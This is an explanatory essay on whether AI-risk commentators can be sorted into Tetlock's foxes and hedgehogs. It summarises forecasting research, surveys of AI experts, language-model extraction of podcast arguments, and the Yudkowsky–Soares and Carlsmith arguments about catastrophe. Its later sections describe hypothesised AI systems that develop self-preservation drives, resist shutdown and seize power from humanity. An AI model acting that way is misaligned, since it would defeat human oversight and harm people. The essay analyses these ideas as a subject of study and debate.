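# Foxes, Hedgehogs and AI Risk: Can the Commentators Be Sorted?

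## What are foxes and hedgehogs, and what did Tetlock find about them?

Foxes and hedgehogs are people with two different styles of reasoning. A hedgehog explains most things through one framework, a connected set of assumptions from which predictions follow, and confidently extends it to new cases. A fox combines several partial explanations, qualifies them and revises them often. The psychologist Philip Tetlock borrowed the names to sort political experts, compared their forecasts with what later happened, and reported in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* that foxes forecast better.

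Tetlock's result is appealing to anyone trying to follow the argument over AI risk, the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe. Most of the events in dispute have not happened, so nobody can yet check who is right about them. A reader who could identify good forecasters by how they think would have some basis for judging their claims. Whether sorting forecasters this way works for AI as well as for politics depends a good deal on what Tetlock measured.

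### From Archilochus to Berlin

The names come from a line by Archilochus, a Greek poet of the seventh century BC: "The fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing." The philosopher Isaiah Berlin made it famous in *The Hedgehog and the Fox* (1953), an essay on Leo Tolstoy's view of history. Berlin warned that scholars disagree about the line's meaning, and that it may mean only that a cunning fox still cannot get past the hedgehog's single defence. He used it figuratively to distinguish writers who "relate everything to a single central vision" from writers who pursue many ends that need not fit together.

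Berlin counted Plato, Dante and Dostoevsky as hedgehogs and Aristotle, Shakespeare and Goethe as foxes, but said he did not mean the classification to be rigid. *Tribute by Leon Wieseltier* (1998) recited the list in Berlin's memory and added Berlin to the foxes. According to the website Contemporary Thinkers, Berlin's thesis about Tolstoy was that he was a fox who thought he was a hedgehog, so even in Berlin's original account a person could be wrong about his own label. Berlin did not claim that either kind of thinker was right more often, and he later said he had meant the whole thing as an intellectual game.

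### Tetlock's study

Tetlock measured whether people were foxes or hedgehogs. In his book's first chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, he described foxes as people who draw on many traditions and accept ambiguity and contradiction as normal, and hedgehogs as people who work devotedly within one tradition and apply formulas to ill-defined problems.

Tetlock recalled in *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock* that he began in the 1980s with specialists on the Soviet Union and later widened the project. According to Tschoegl and Armstrong's *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (2007), he recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and had collected 82,361 forecasts from them by 2003. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), a Cato Unbound essay by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, puts the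 number at about 28,000. The larger figure probably counts every probability separately, since each question had three possible answers. For example, an expert might have to divide ten points among growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%. The questions covered topics inside and outside the experts' own fields, and most came due within one, three or five years.

Tetlock graded the answers partly on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. The experts did badly on it. In a 2017 interview, Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said that when they were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time.

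The Brier score, which later forecasting tournaments made standard, penalizes that kind of overconfidence. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions, so a lower score is better. If an expert gives 90% to each of ten events and seven of them happen, seven answers score (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 each, three score (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 each, and the average is 0.25. Answering 50% every time would also have scored 0.25, and answering 70% would have scored 0.21.

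As a group, Tetlock's experts barely beat well-informed non-experts, and neither did well against simple rules. Popular accounts turned this into the claim that experts do no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) rejects that claim as an exaggeration. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, points out that Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts. He also repeats the economist Bryan Caplan's complaint that the questions were hard and the answer options all sensible, which makes random guessing look better than it would if the options included absurd ones, such as growth of a million per cent.

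Tetlock then looked for what separated the better experts from the worse. According to a reviewer in Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, education, years of experience, access to classified information and being on the left or the right made no significant difference. Optimism or pessimism about human prospects had a weak effect, and style of reasoning had the strongest. The reviewer copied the following scores from the book. Higher is better, and the experts as a whole score zero.

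| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models (autoregressive distributed lag) | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case's recent trend | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation of each case's recent trend | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0.00 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |

Foxes' forecasts were better than guessing, but hedgehogs' were not. Even foxes did worse than a rule that simply projected the recent past forward, so the study gives little reason to trust anyone's unaided judgment.

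The oddest result was that hedgehogs forecast worse inside their own field than outside it, while foxes, as expected, forecast better. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions within their specialism. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, gives two suspected causes: a rigid view leads to larger errors the further ahead its holder forecasts, and hedgehogs become less flexible the more they know.

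"Long-range" here means no more than about five years, the limit of the book's main questions. In 2022, Tetlock and his co-authors scored a few older forecasts, some of which had run for 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The samples were small, and the team had no measure of these forecasters' thinking styles, so the evidence in favour of foxes does not extend to forecasts made decades ahead.

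Hedgehogs forecast less accurately than foxes largely because they predicted change too often, and they learned less from being wrong. Tetlock measured this learning against Bayes' theorem, which specifies how far new evidence should move a belief. After a failed forecast, foxes moved their beliefs 59% of the distance the theorem required and hedgehogs 19%. After a successful one, by LeCompte's account, foxes moved 60% and hedgehogs 80%. Hedgehogs therefore moved about four times as much of the required distance after a success as after a failure, while foxes moved about the same share in both cases.

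Fame was weakly correlated with worse forecasts. Tschoegl and Armstrong relay Tetlock's explanation that combative, single-minded experts make better television than those who keep qualifying their claims. If he is right, the best-known voices in any public debate will include a larger share of hedgehogs than their field as a whole.

### A continuum, and what hedgehogs are good for

Tetlock and Gardner describe foxes and hedgehogs as two overlapping but statistically distinguishable groups, and Collins describes a continuum. Most people sit somewhere between the ends. A commentator's leaning towards the hedgehog end is a reason to discount their forecasts somewhat, but it does not show that any particular forecast is wrong. Politically extreme hedgehogs did far worse than moderate ones, while extremity made little difference among foxes.

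Gardner and Tetlock concede in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that when something very surprising happens, some hedgehog has usually predicted it. The summary of Tetlock's talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007) lists civil war in Yugoslavia, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of the internet bubble among the hedgehogs' hits, and a global depression and a Dow Jones index at 36,000 among their misses. Tetlock tried giving extra credit for bold forecasts that came true, but no reasonable amount closed the gap with the foxes.

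Hedgehogs hold every sort of extreme view, so a few of them will be right about almost any upheaval. A single correct forecast is therefore weak evidence that a hedgehog's framework was sound. But whether the correct forecasts are worth the false alarms is, as Gardner and Tetlock say, a value judgment. Someone who fears one enormous loss more than a hundred wasted precautions may reasonably keep listening to a forecaster with poor average accuracy.

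The fox's style has a weakness too, which Tetlock found when he asked experts to work through detailed scenarios. One exercise was about the possible break-up of Canada, around the time of Quebec's referendum on independence. When asked without the scenarios, experts gave probabilities that summed to 1, as they must. After Tetlock split the outcomes into many sub-scenarios, with different election results, economic conditions and degrees of bitterness, the probabilities summed to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for foxes. Each story sounded plausible, and foxes gave weight to too many of them. Even after foxes adjusted their numbers to sum to 1 again, their accuracy had dropped to the hedgehogs' level.

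That exercise went wrong because foxes entertain many views at once, which is also the usual explanation of their success. In *The Signal and the Noise*, Nate Silver, the American statistician known for his election forecasts, reports Tetlock's remark that foxes often manage "inside their heads" what others would do "with a whole group of hedgehogs". GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* reproduces the passage. If one hedgehog is sure that a regime will fall and another is sure that it will last, each may be badly wrong, but in opposite directions, so averaging their forecasts cancels much of the error. A fox weighs both arguments and gets close to that average without needing a group.

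Tetlock's data fit the remark. Collins reports that the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the average of the foxes' forecasts beat only about 70% of individual foxes. Foxes gained less from averaging because they had already done part of it themselves. The two averages were about equally accurate, so averaging hedgehogs' forecasts works about as well as averaging foxes' forecasts, provided that the hedgehogs disagree with one another.

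### Other terms from forecasting

A forecaster can estimate whether a certain coalition government will fall within a year in two ways. An outside view is a forecast based on how often similar cases turned out a certain way. If 15 out of 100 similar governments fell within a year, the outside view is a forecast of about 15%. Those 100 governments are the reference class, and the share that fell is the base rate. An inside view is a forecast based on the details and mechanism of the case itself, such as this government's majority, quarrels and budget, and what they will cause.

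An outside view is only as good as its reference class, and two careful people may choose different classes. An inside view can miss a factor that nobody thought of. Either style of reasoner may use either view. A fox will often use an inside view as one input among several, and a hedgehog may cling to a single historical analogy, which is a kind of outside view.

Tetlock's later work also produced the term "superforecaster". AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015. The tournament had several hundred questions, generally about geopolitical events more than a month and less than a year away. The organisers used Brier's original formula, which also counts the error in the probability that the event won't happen, so scores on yes-or-no questions are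 double those worked out above. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, which called its best performers superforecasters. A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions. The team selected superforecasters for accuracy, so the word does not mean fox. Researchers have since asked some superforecasters about AI.

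People who argue about AI risk often cite their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. This number is a position, and a fox or a hedgehog may hold any position. Tetlock made the same point about other subjects when he spoke to Knowledge at Wharton. He said a hedgehog may be a libertarian or a socialist, a "doomster" who thinks environmental apocalypse is close or a "boomster" who expects the opposite. Each hedgehog has one big idea and great confidence in it.

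## How could one tell whether an AI commentator is a fox or a hedgehog?

The words "fox" and "hedgehog" each bundle several traits together. A coder, meaning someone who sorts texts into categories by fixed rules, would have to answer four questions separately about each AI commentator:

- How many frameworks does the person use to reach a conclusion?
- How confident are they in it?
- What is the conclusion?
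- How far do they change their view after one of their forecasts fails?

In Tetlock's sample, a single framework, great confidence and slow learning tended to go together, but one person can have some of these traits without the others. An economist might reason about AI only from earlier waves of automation, as a hedgehog would, but still be cautious enough to give only a 60% chance that new jobs will replace the lost ones. A colleague might combine history, engineering and politics, as a fox would, and end up 98% sure, with a hedgehog's confidence.

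The list includes the commentator's conclusion so that coders can keep it separate from the other answers. Someone who finds talk of human extinction absurd may see every pessimist as obsessed with one idea, and a pessimist may think the same of people who trust the technology.

Revision is the hardest of the four to observe. A forecast that AI will cause extinction by 2100 cannot be proved wrong before then, but many people who make such forecasts also predict what AI systems will be able to do next year, and those predictions can be checked sooner. A coder should also record what changed, because a commentator who brings forward the expected date of human-level AI by ten years may not have changed the framework behind it.

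### Asking people directly

Tetlock sorted his experts by their answers to a questionnaire about how they think. A questionnaire is easy to give, but well-known commentators may not reply, and people can be wrong about themselves, as Berlin thought Tolstoy was.

Surveys of AI experts can also measure their opinions rather than their style. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. Field drew nine statements from 42 interviews in which AI researchers had responded to arguments about existential risk. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed with each statement, and Field looked at which answers tended to occur together.

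People's views fell into two clusters. Those who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" perspective. In the other cluster, the "AI as uncontrollable agent" perspective, people tended to believe both that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

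Belonging to either cluster doesn't make someone a hedgehog. A cluster means that people who accept one statement are more likely than average to accept another, however they reached those views. Someone with five separate reasons to expect AI to remain a tool would accept the same statements as someone with one. The statements also support each other. An AI without goals has no reason to resist a shutdown, so a consistent person who thinks AI has no goals will lean towards thinking it won't resist being shut down, whether they are a fox or a hedgehog.

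The clusters are also loose. Field linked two answers when their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that minimum one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Before reading anything, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should worry about them. These statements belong to opposite clusters, but if the same people rated both, at least 20% agreed with both.

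Part of the pattern may come from what people have read. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", which covers methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that unfamiliarity with safety research explains some of the scepticism, though people who are already worried may read more about the subject.

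The survey came closest to testing whether respondents revise their views when Field gave each of them one of four short readings at random and then asked about the same statements again. Three of the readings warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Opinions hardly changed, which Field takes as a sign of settled worldviews. But a short reading is much weaker evidence than a failed forecast, and an expert who already knew the argument had no reason to change their mind. The sample was also small and partly self-selected. About 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from one Cambridge fellowship.

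### Scoring what people write

Psychologists have an older method of scoring reasoning from text, called integrative complexity, and Tetlock co-wrote a 1992 account of it. According to *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex* (2019), it measures differentiation, which is recognising several perspectives on an issue, and integration, which is showing how they connect. Coders score a passage on a seven-level scale. A flat statement that AI will destroy most jobs would score at the bottom. A writer who adds that past technologies created new jobs, without connecting the two views, shows differentiation. A writer who also explains what would decide between them shows both differentiation and integration.

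Writing that scores high looks a lot like a fox's. The score is evidence of how many perspectives a person considers, but much weaker evidence of their confidence, and it cannot show what they did after a failed forecast. Hand scoring is also slow, and specialists in the method have warned that counting words cannot replace it.

Researchers can check whether such features correlate with accuracy only when the outcomes of the forecasts are known. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used data from the tournament that produced the superforecasters. They had a language model, GPT-4o, score 55,463 explanations that forecasters had written for their probabilities, rating each explanation on 60 patterns of reasoning from 0 to 2. They combined these scores into a single number and compared it with accuracy.

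Several patterns each match one of the four questions fairly closely. "Simplification bias" means forcing a complicated situation into a simple view. "Extreme confidence" means writing that something will or will not happen, or is nearly certain. "Dialectical reasoning" means acknowledging considerations that point to different conclusions, typically with "however" or "on the other hand".

Simplification bias, extreme confidence and relying on the inside view alone went with worse forecasts. Dialectical reasoning, the most fox-like pattern, received no weight in the combined score, because the statistical method dropped patterns that added little to the others. In earlier studies, however, dialectical phrasing, as detected by software, was among the best predictors of a forecaster's accuracy. Confidence was not a simple warning sign, since calling an outcome inevitable or impossible went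 with slightly better forecasts once the method had allowed for the other patterns.

The combined score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast, where 1 would be a perfect match. Averaged over at least ten explanations by the same person, it correlated at 0.51 with that person's accuracy. Anyone coding AI commentators should therefore read a good deal of each person's work before labelling them. The score was also better at picking out poor forecasters than at separating good ones from the best, so it is better evidence for discounting someone than for trusting them.

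Human readers can be worse than the language model at judging explanations. In the tournament's last season, forecasters used a checklist of good practice to rate the usefulness of one another's explanations. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, against 0.23 for the model's score on the same explanations. Raters favoured longer explanations, though length had almost nothing to do with accuracy, and they hardly penalised extreme confidence. Their average agreement with one another was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a later experiment with different questions, human ratings did slightly better than the model on single forecasts, so the gap depends on the setting. Even so, a long essay on AI risk, full of facts, could easily earn its author an undeserved reputation for careful thinking.

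It is unclear how well this carries over to AI commentary. Half of the tournament explanations were 35 words or shorter. The forecasters were making short-run predictions and wanted a good score, whereas someone who writes a book about AI risk is usually trying to persuade.

### Extracting arguments with language models

Language models can also extract the structure of an argument, which bears more directly on how many frameworks a commentator uses. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) did this for the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose interviews typically last two to three hours. The paper's September 2026 version covers nearly every episode up to March of that year. Two models worked separately from summaries of what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, listing the premises for each conclusion and how they joined into a chain of reasoning. A third model made the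 final decision.

The models found 1,943 conclusions, and only 118 of them (6.1%) rested on more than one chain. One chain can combine a historical pattern with an engineering claim, and one framework can produce a dozen chains, so these figures don't show that most guests are hedgehogs. The count also depends on how a coder separates one argument from another. For example, the models treated the AI researcher Andrew Ng's claim that AI would concentrate wealth and power as a premise of another conclusion, while a doctoral student who checked the output had listed it as a separate conclusion. The student thought both readings were reasonable.

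Pessimistic conclusions had 5.85 premises on average, optimistic ones 5.47 and neutral ones 5.33. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists on this podcast may have felt they had to argue at greater length. The gap between pessimistic and optimistic conclusions is less than half a premise, and a longer argument doesn't need more frameworks. If every premise has to be true, adding premises makes the argument weaker. Within any one topic, optimists and pessimists also used about the same mix of facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. These figures are not evidence that either side reasons in a more fox-like way.

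Koçak and colleagues then grouped the chains on existential risk by causal mechanism. They found 38 mechanisms on the optimistic side and 32 on the pessimistic side, and sorted them under five questions. The table gives the most common mechanism on each side and how many speakers used it.

| Question | Optimists | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| How fast can decisive capability emerge? | There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence (10) | Technology outruns human control (10) |
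| Can people engineer an AI's motives and keep control? | AI lacks the drives that evolution gave humans (5) | Misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no place for people (12) |
| Is the danger human misuse or AI acting by itself? | AI is a tool, and the harm comes from its users (8) | A few powerful actors use AI to control everyone else (7) |
| Will advanced AI protect humanity or succeed it? | AI solves other threats to survival (5) | AI makes humans obsolete (6) |
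| Is precaution premature or overdue? | Other catastrophes deserve attention first (5) | Complacency and denial delay safety work (6) |

Neither side depends on one big idea, but the members of each side could still be hedgehogs, each with a different idea. Of the 70 mechanisms, 30 were each raised by only one speaker. To classify a guest, a coder would need everything that guest had argued, but the catalogue groups arguments by mechanism rather than by guest.

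Koçak and colleagues also looked for the points where opposing arguments first diverge. Claims about causes made up 40% of these points and forecasts 26%. Claims about present or past facts made up only 19%, although they were 39% of all premises. The researchers summarise the existential-risk debate as a dispute over whether AI is a designed artefact that its makers can control or a process that will surprise them. This is close to Field's contrast between tools and agents, and it too is a difference in what people believe.

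### Coding one argument by hand

The classification below applies the four questions to one argument that Koçak and colleagues extracted from a podcast interview with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. They did not label anyone a fox or a hedgehog themselves.

LeCun concluded that the catastrophic risks of AI, such as rogue superintelligence, bioweapons and persuasion attacks, are overstated and manageable. He reached this by three parallel routes, which seem to match the three dangers:

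- Superintelligence will arrive gradually, so engineers can add safeguards as they go, much as turbojets became safer over decades. AI systems have no built-in desire to dominate, and good ones can counter rogue ones.
- Language models add little to what a would-be bioweapon maker could find in a library, and building the weapon takes practical expertise.
- People will have AI assistants that block manipulative messages like a spam filter, and countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs.

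Koçak and colleagues compare this with an argument by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, and likened the attempt to building a perpetual motion machine. He argued that control would require extremely complex software to run without bugs for a century or more, that nobody can fully verify a system that modifies itself, and that an existential failure leaves no second chance. These claims form a single nested argument.

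On structure alone, LeCun looks more like a fox than Yampolskiy does. But two careful coders could disagree about LeCun.

| Question | One coder's answer | Another coder's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of frameworks | Several: engineering history, evolution, competition between AIs, the practical difficulty of making weapons | One: AI is a product that engineers improve step by step |
| Confidence | Moderate: he called the risks manageable, which allows that they exist | High: he stated his premises without qualification |
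| Conclusion | Optimistic | Optimistic |
| Revision after a miss | Unknown from one interview | Unknown from one interview |

The second coder could add that LeCun has put the probability of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, as Field notes, and that Yampolskiy has put it at 99%. The two men are therefore about equally confident in opposite predictions.

The number of frameworks is harder to settle. Koçak and colleagues' models found seven conflicts between the two arguments, and four of them followed from a single one, over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. If LeCun is wrong about that, much of the rest of his case on superintelligence weakens too, which favours the second coder. The models judged two other conflicts to be independent of it, which favours the first coder. These are over whether good AIs could undo the damage done by rogue ones and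 whether the history of countermeasures applies to disasters that allow no recovery.

The parallel routes support the first coder less than they seem to, because such routes resemble a fox's reasoning only when they bear on the same question. Suppose each of the three routes has an 80% chance of being sound, independently of the others. If any one of them were enough to establish the conclusion, the chance of establishing it would be about 99%. If each route deals with a different danger, all three have to be sound, and the chance falls to about 51%.

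Coders could reduce such disagreements by agreeing on a test beforehand, such as counting two premises as separate frameworks only if one could be false without undermining the other. By that test, LeCun used several partial explanations, though his case on superintelligence depended heavily on one of them. He was also highly confident, and it is unknown how often he has revised his views, so neither label describes him well. Yampolskiy's argument could be divided too, since the limits of verification and the lack of second chances are separate points. It would be sensible to use coders with opposite opinions about AI, because each may be quicker to notice when the other side's arguments rest on one big idea.

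### What public talk leaves out

All text-based methods face the objection that people leave out some of their reasoning when they talk. In the podcast study, 76% of conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker had left unstated. The models filled in these premises by assuming that the speaker meant to be coherent, which could make arguments tidier than they were. The models also worked from summaries that left out digressions, although a coder would want to see a fox's asides and second thoughts. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains without reservation, but they checked them against the same summaries, so they could not have noticed what was missing. Someone who uses several frameworks in an interview probably does think that way, but using only one is weaker evidence of a hedgehog because the speaker may have run out of time to bring in others.

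Public arguments may also differ from private ones. Koçak and colleagues note that the expressed reasoning they analysed need not match the reasoning that produced an opinion. Karvetski and colleagues say written explanations can omit what is hard to put into words and include justifications invented afterwards. These faults matter less for judging forecasts, since the tournament explanations still contained information about accuracy. But tournament forecasters gained nothing by sounding sure. An advocate may drop doubts in public that they would admit to a colleague, so a coder should give extra weight to dated probabilities on questions that someone will later score.

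The last objection is that the media favour single-minded speakers, as Tetlock suspected television does. This is a serious problem for any claim about AI experts as a whole, because Fridman chooses the guests and the podcast doesn't show how the people he did not invite reason. It is less serious for judging one guest, because a coder can also read the guest's papers, which may give five arguments where the guest gave only one on air.

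## Do arguments that AI will almost certainly kill everyone rest on a single framework?

The best-known argument of this kind depends heavily on one framework, a picture of what highly capable minds are like. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and Soares is its president. Their thesis, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes in full, is that if anyone uses methods and understanding like today's to build a superintelligence, meaning an AI smarter and more capable than humans, everyone on Earth will die.

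The claim is conditional on someone building such a system, which its authors want governments to prevent. In its statement of the argument, MIRI says its research leaders would put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response soon.

### The argument step by step

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| 1. Intelligence gave humans power over other animals, and machines can have more of it. | Better thinking brings power |
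| 2. Engineers grow AIs instead of designing them. An automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the AI performs well, and nobody understands the result in detail. | Little beyond how companies now build AI |
| 3. Training an AI to succeed at hard tasks produces something that pursues goals. | Capable minds steer towards outcomes |
| 4. Those goals will differ from the ones its trainers intended. | Capable minds steer towards outcomes, and training sets the outcomes haphazardly |
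| 5. Almost any such goal is easier to reach if the AI takes the resources people need and stops them interfering. | Capable minds steer towards outcomes |
| 6. A superintelligence would win the conflict. | Better thinking brings power |
| 7. Engineers get one try, because nobody survives a failure to learn from it. | A sharp line separates AIs too weak to kill everyone from AIs that can |

Steps 3, 4 and 5 all weaken if their shared assumption about minds is wrong. An AI that was just a large bundle of skills, without lasting goals, could not have the wrong goals and would gain nothing by taking humanity's resources.

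Soares defended the assumption in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, his review of a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He argued that an AI able to design a working molecular machine must focus on what the machine will do in the world, and that this is already planning toward an objective. Carlsmith was fairly sympathetic, but asked whether such planning has to be general enough to produce a drive for power. A squirrel hides nuts for the winter without taking every other useful precaution, and AlphaStar, an AI that plays the computer game StarCraft, makes clever plans that would not carry over to anything else.

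The main analogy given for step 4 is evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception. Carlsmith doubts that this is strong evidence, because engineers will try to prevent that kind of result, whereas nothing in evolution did.

Steps 1 and 6 share a different assumption. Soares thinks an AI could win using molecular machines, engineered diseases, unlimited hacking or manipulation of human minds. His argument doesn't depend on any particular one of these, but it does assume that such projects are limited mainly by thinking, rather than by factories, experiments or time. An AI could be immensely powerful without having lasting goals, so a strict coder would count two frameworks in the book. Two is still few for such a confident conclusion, which fails if either framework does.

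### How structure changes the odds

As with LeCun's three routes, it matters whether an argument needs all of its parts to be true or only one. If an argument needs six independent premises, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or 26%, so a reader could think each premise likely and still think the conclusion probably false. If any one of three independent routes would lead to disaster, and each has a 30% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.7³, or 34%, so the chance of disaster is 66%.

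Two premises are independent if learning whether one is true would not change the estimate for the other. Premises drawn from a single framework are correlated, which moves the two results in opposite directions.

| Argument | Independent | Partly correlated | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six premises at 80%, all needed | 26% | 55% | 80% |
| Three routes at 30%, one is enough | 66% | 45% | 30% |

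The 55% figure is based on the premises sharing an assumption that has a 75% chance of being true. Each premise has a 95% chance of being true if the assumption is true and a 35% chance if it is false, so its overall chance is still 80%. The 45% figure is based on a 25% chance that AI is very hard to control. Each route has a 90% chance of leading to disaster if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't, so its overall chance is still 30%.

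So a shared framework makes a long chain of premises more believable than multiplying their probabilities suggests, but it also limits how believable the chain can be. In the example, the six premises almost never all hold when the shared assumption is false, so nobody can be more confident in the conclusion than in the assumption. Someone who is 95% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, and whose whole case comes from one framework, must be at least 95% sure of the framework.

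Carlsmith suggested a blunt version of this calculation to Soares, which was to estimate the chance of human-level AI by 2070 and then the chance that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about what follows.

### The dispute over stages

Critics can present the book's case as a long list of claims that must all be true. Lawfare judged the thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align an AI (to make its goals match what people want), whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

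Yudkowsky and Soares answer that many paths lead to the same end. Their book compares its forecast to predicting that an ice cube in hot water will melt, which is easy even though nobody can say where each molecule will go. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes loss of control as the one "easy call" that Yudkowsky and Soares think anyone can make about AI's future. But people have often watched ice melt, and nobody has seen what a superintelligence does. Most of the paths also fall within step 6. They make an AI more likely to win if it wants to, but they don't show that it would want to.

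Their other answer concerns the arithmetic. In August 2015 Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Yudkowsky later used this as his main example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. By then Trump had passed four stages, and Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

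Yudkowsky blames the multiple stage fallacy on three habits. People forget to ask how likely each stage is *given that all the earlier ones have happened*, and find it hard to imagine how much those successes would change their minds. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can push the combined probability towards zero by adding stages. The AI Alignment Forum entry *Multiple Stage Fallacy* quotes him calling the approach "a doomed methodology".

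That verdict is too strong. In the same post, Yudkowsky had attacked Jeff Kaufman's staged estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he knew of only one likely path, and he wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A participant in the tournament that produced the superforecasters, quoted in the discussion of the post, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. Silver's miss is a single case, which Yudkowsky picked after seeing how it was turning out, so it shows that the three habits can ruin an estimate but not how often they do.

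Carlsmith thinks the right number of stages in an argument depends on the claim. A prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you combines several separate claims, so it is right to multiply their probabilities. When one underlying factor drives several stages, he would make that factor a separate premise.

### Carlsmith's report as a test

Carlsmith's own report shows how much the stages matter, because he published a probability for each premise and reviewers then added theirs. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The report concerns AIs that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or research. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that drastically and permanently reduces how good humanity's future can be, which includes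 more than extinction.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters (medians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building such AIs is possible and affordable | 65% | 30% | 77% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 15% | 75% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 90% | 25% |
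| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently losing power | 40% | 30% | 95% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.4% | 44% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.4% | 65% | 1% |

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, commented under Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that his result surprised him and that he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, gave an overall estimate well above the product of his estimates for each stage, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. In 2023, Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's forecasting team, collected estimates from 21 superforecasters. The median of their overall estimates is about five times the product of their median estimates for each stage, but this is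 weak evidence of bias because the product of medians can differ from the median of products.

When Soares tested himself, he got 77% with three stages and 69% with six, even though he was trying to avoid the multiple-stage fallacy. He also pointed out that answers of about 50% at each stage give 12.5% over three stages and 1.5% over six, and that Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Carlsmith had tried a three-stage version, which also came to about 5%, but he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent, so it was not an independent check.

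Splitting an argument into stages seems to lower the probability estimate, by a tenth in Soares's case and by perhaps a factor of five in Garfinkel's. The reviewers' estimates differ from each other by much more than that. The philosopher David Thorstad estimated 0.00002%, and Soares estimated more than 77%. Even without the two lowest estimates, the highest is nearly 200 times the lowest, although most of these reviewers answered the same six questions.

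In the three-stage versions, Carlsmith and Soares disagree about what follows the first stage, the arrival of such AIs by 2070. If such AIs do arrive by then, Carlsmith's remaining numbers imply a 7% chance of catastrophe and Soares's imply about 90%. Only two stages remain, so the number of stages cannot explain the gap.

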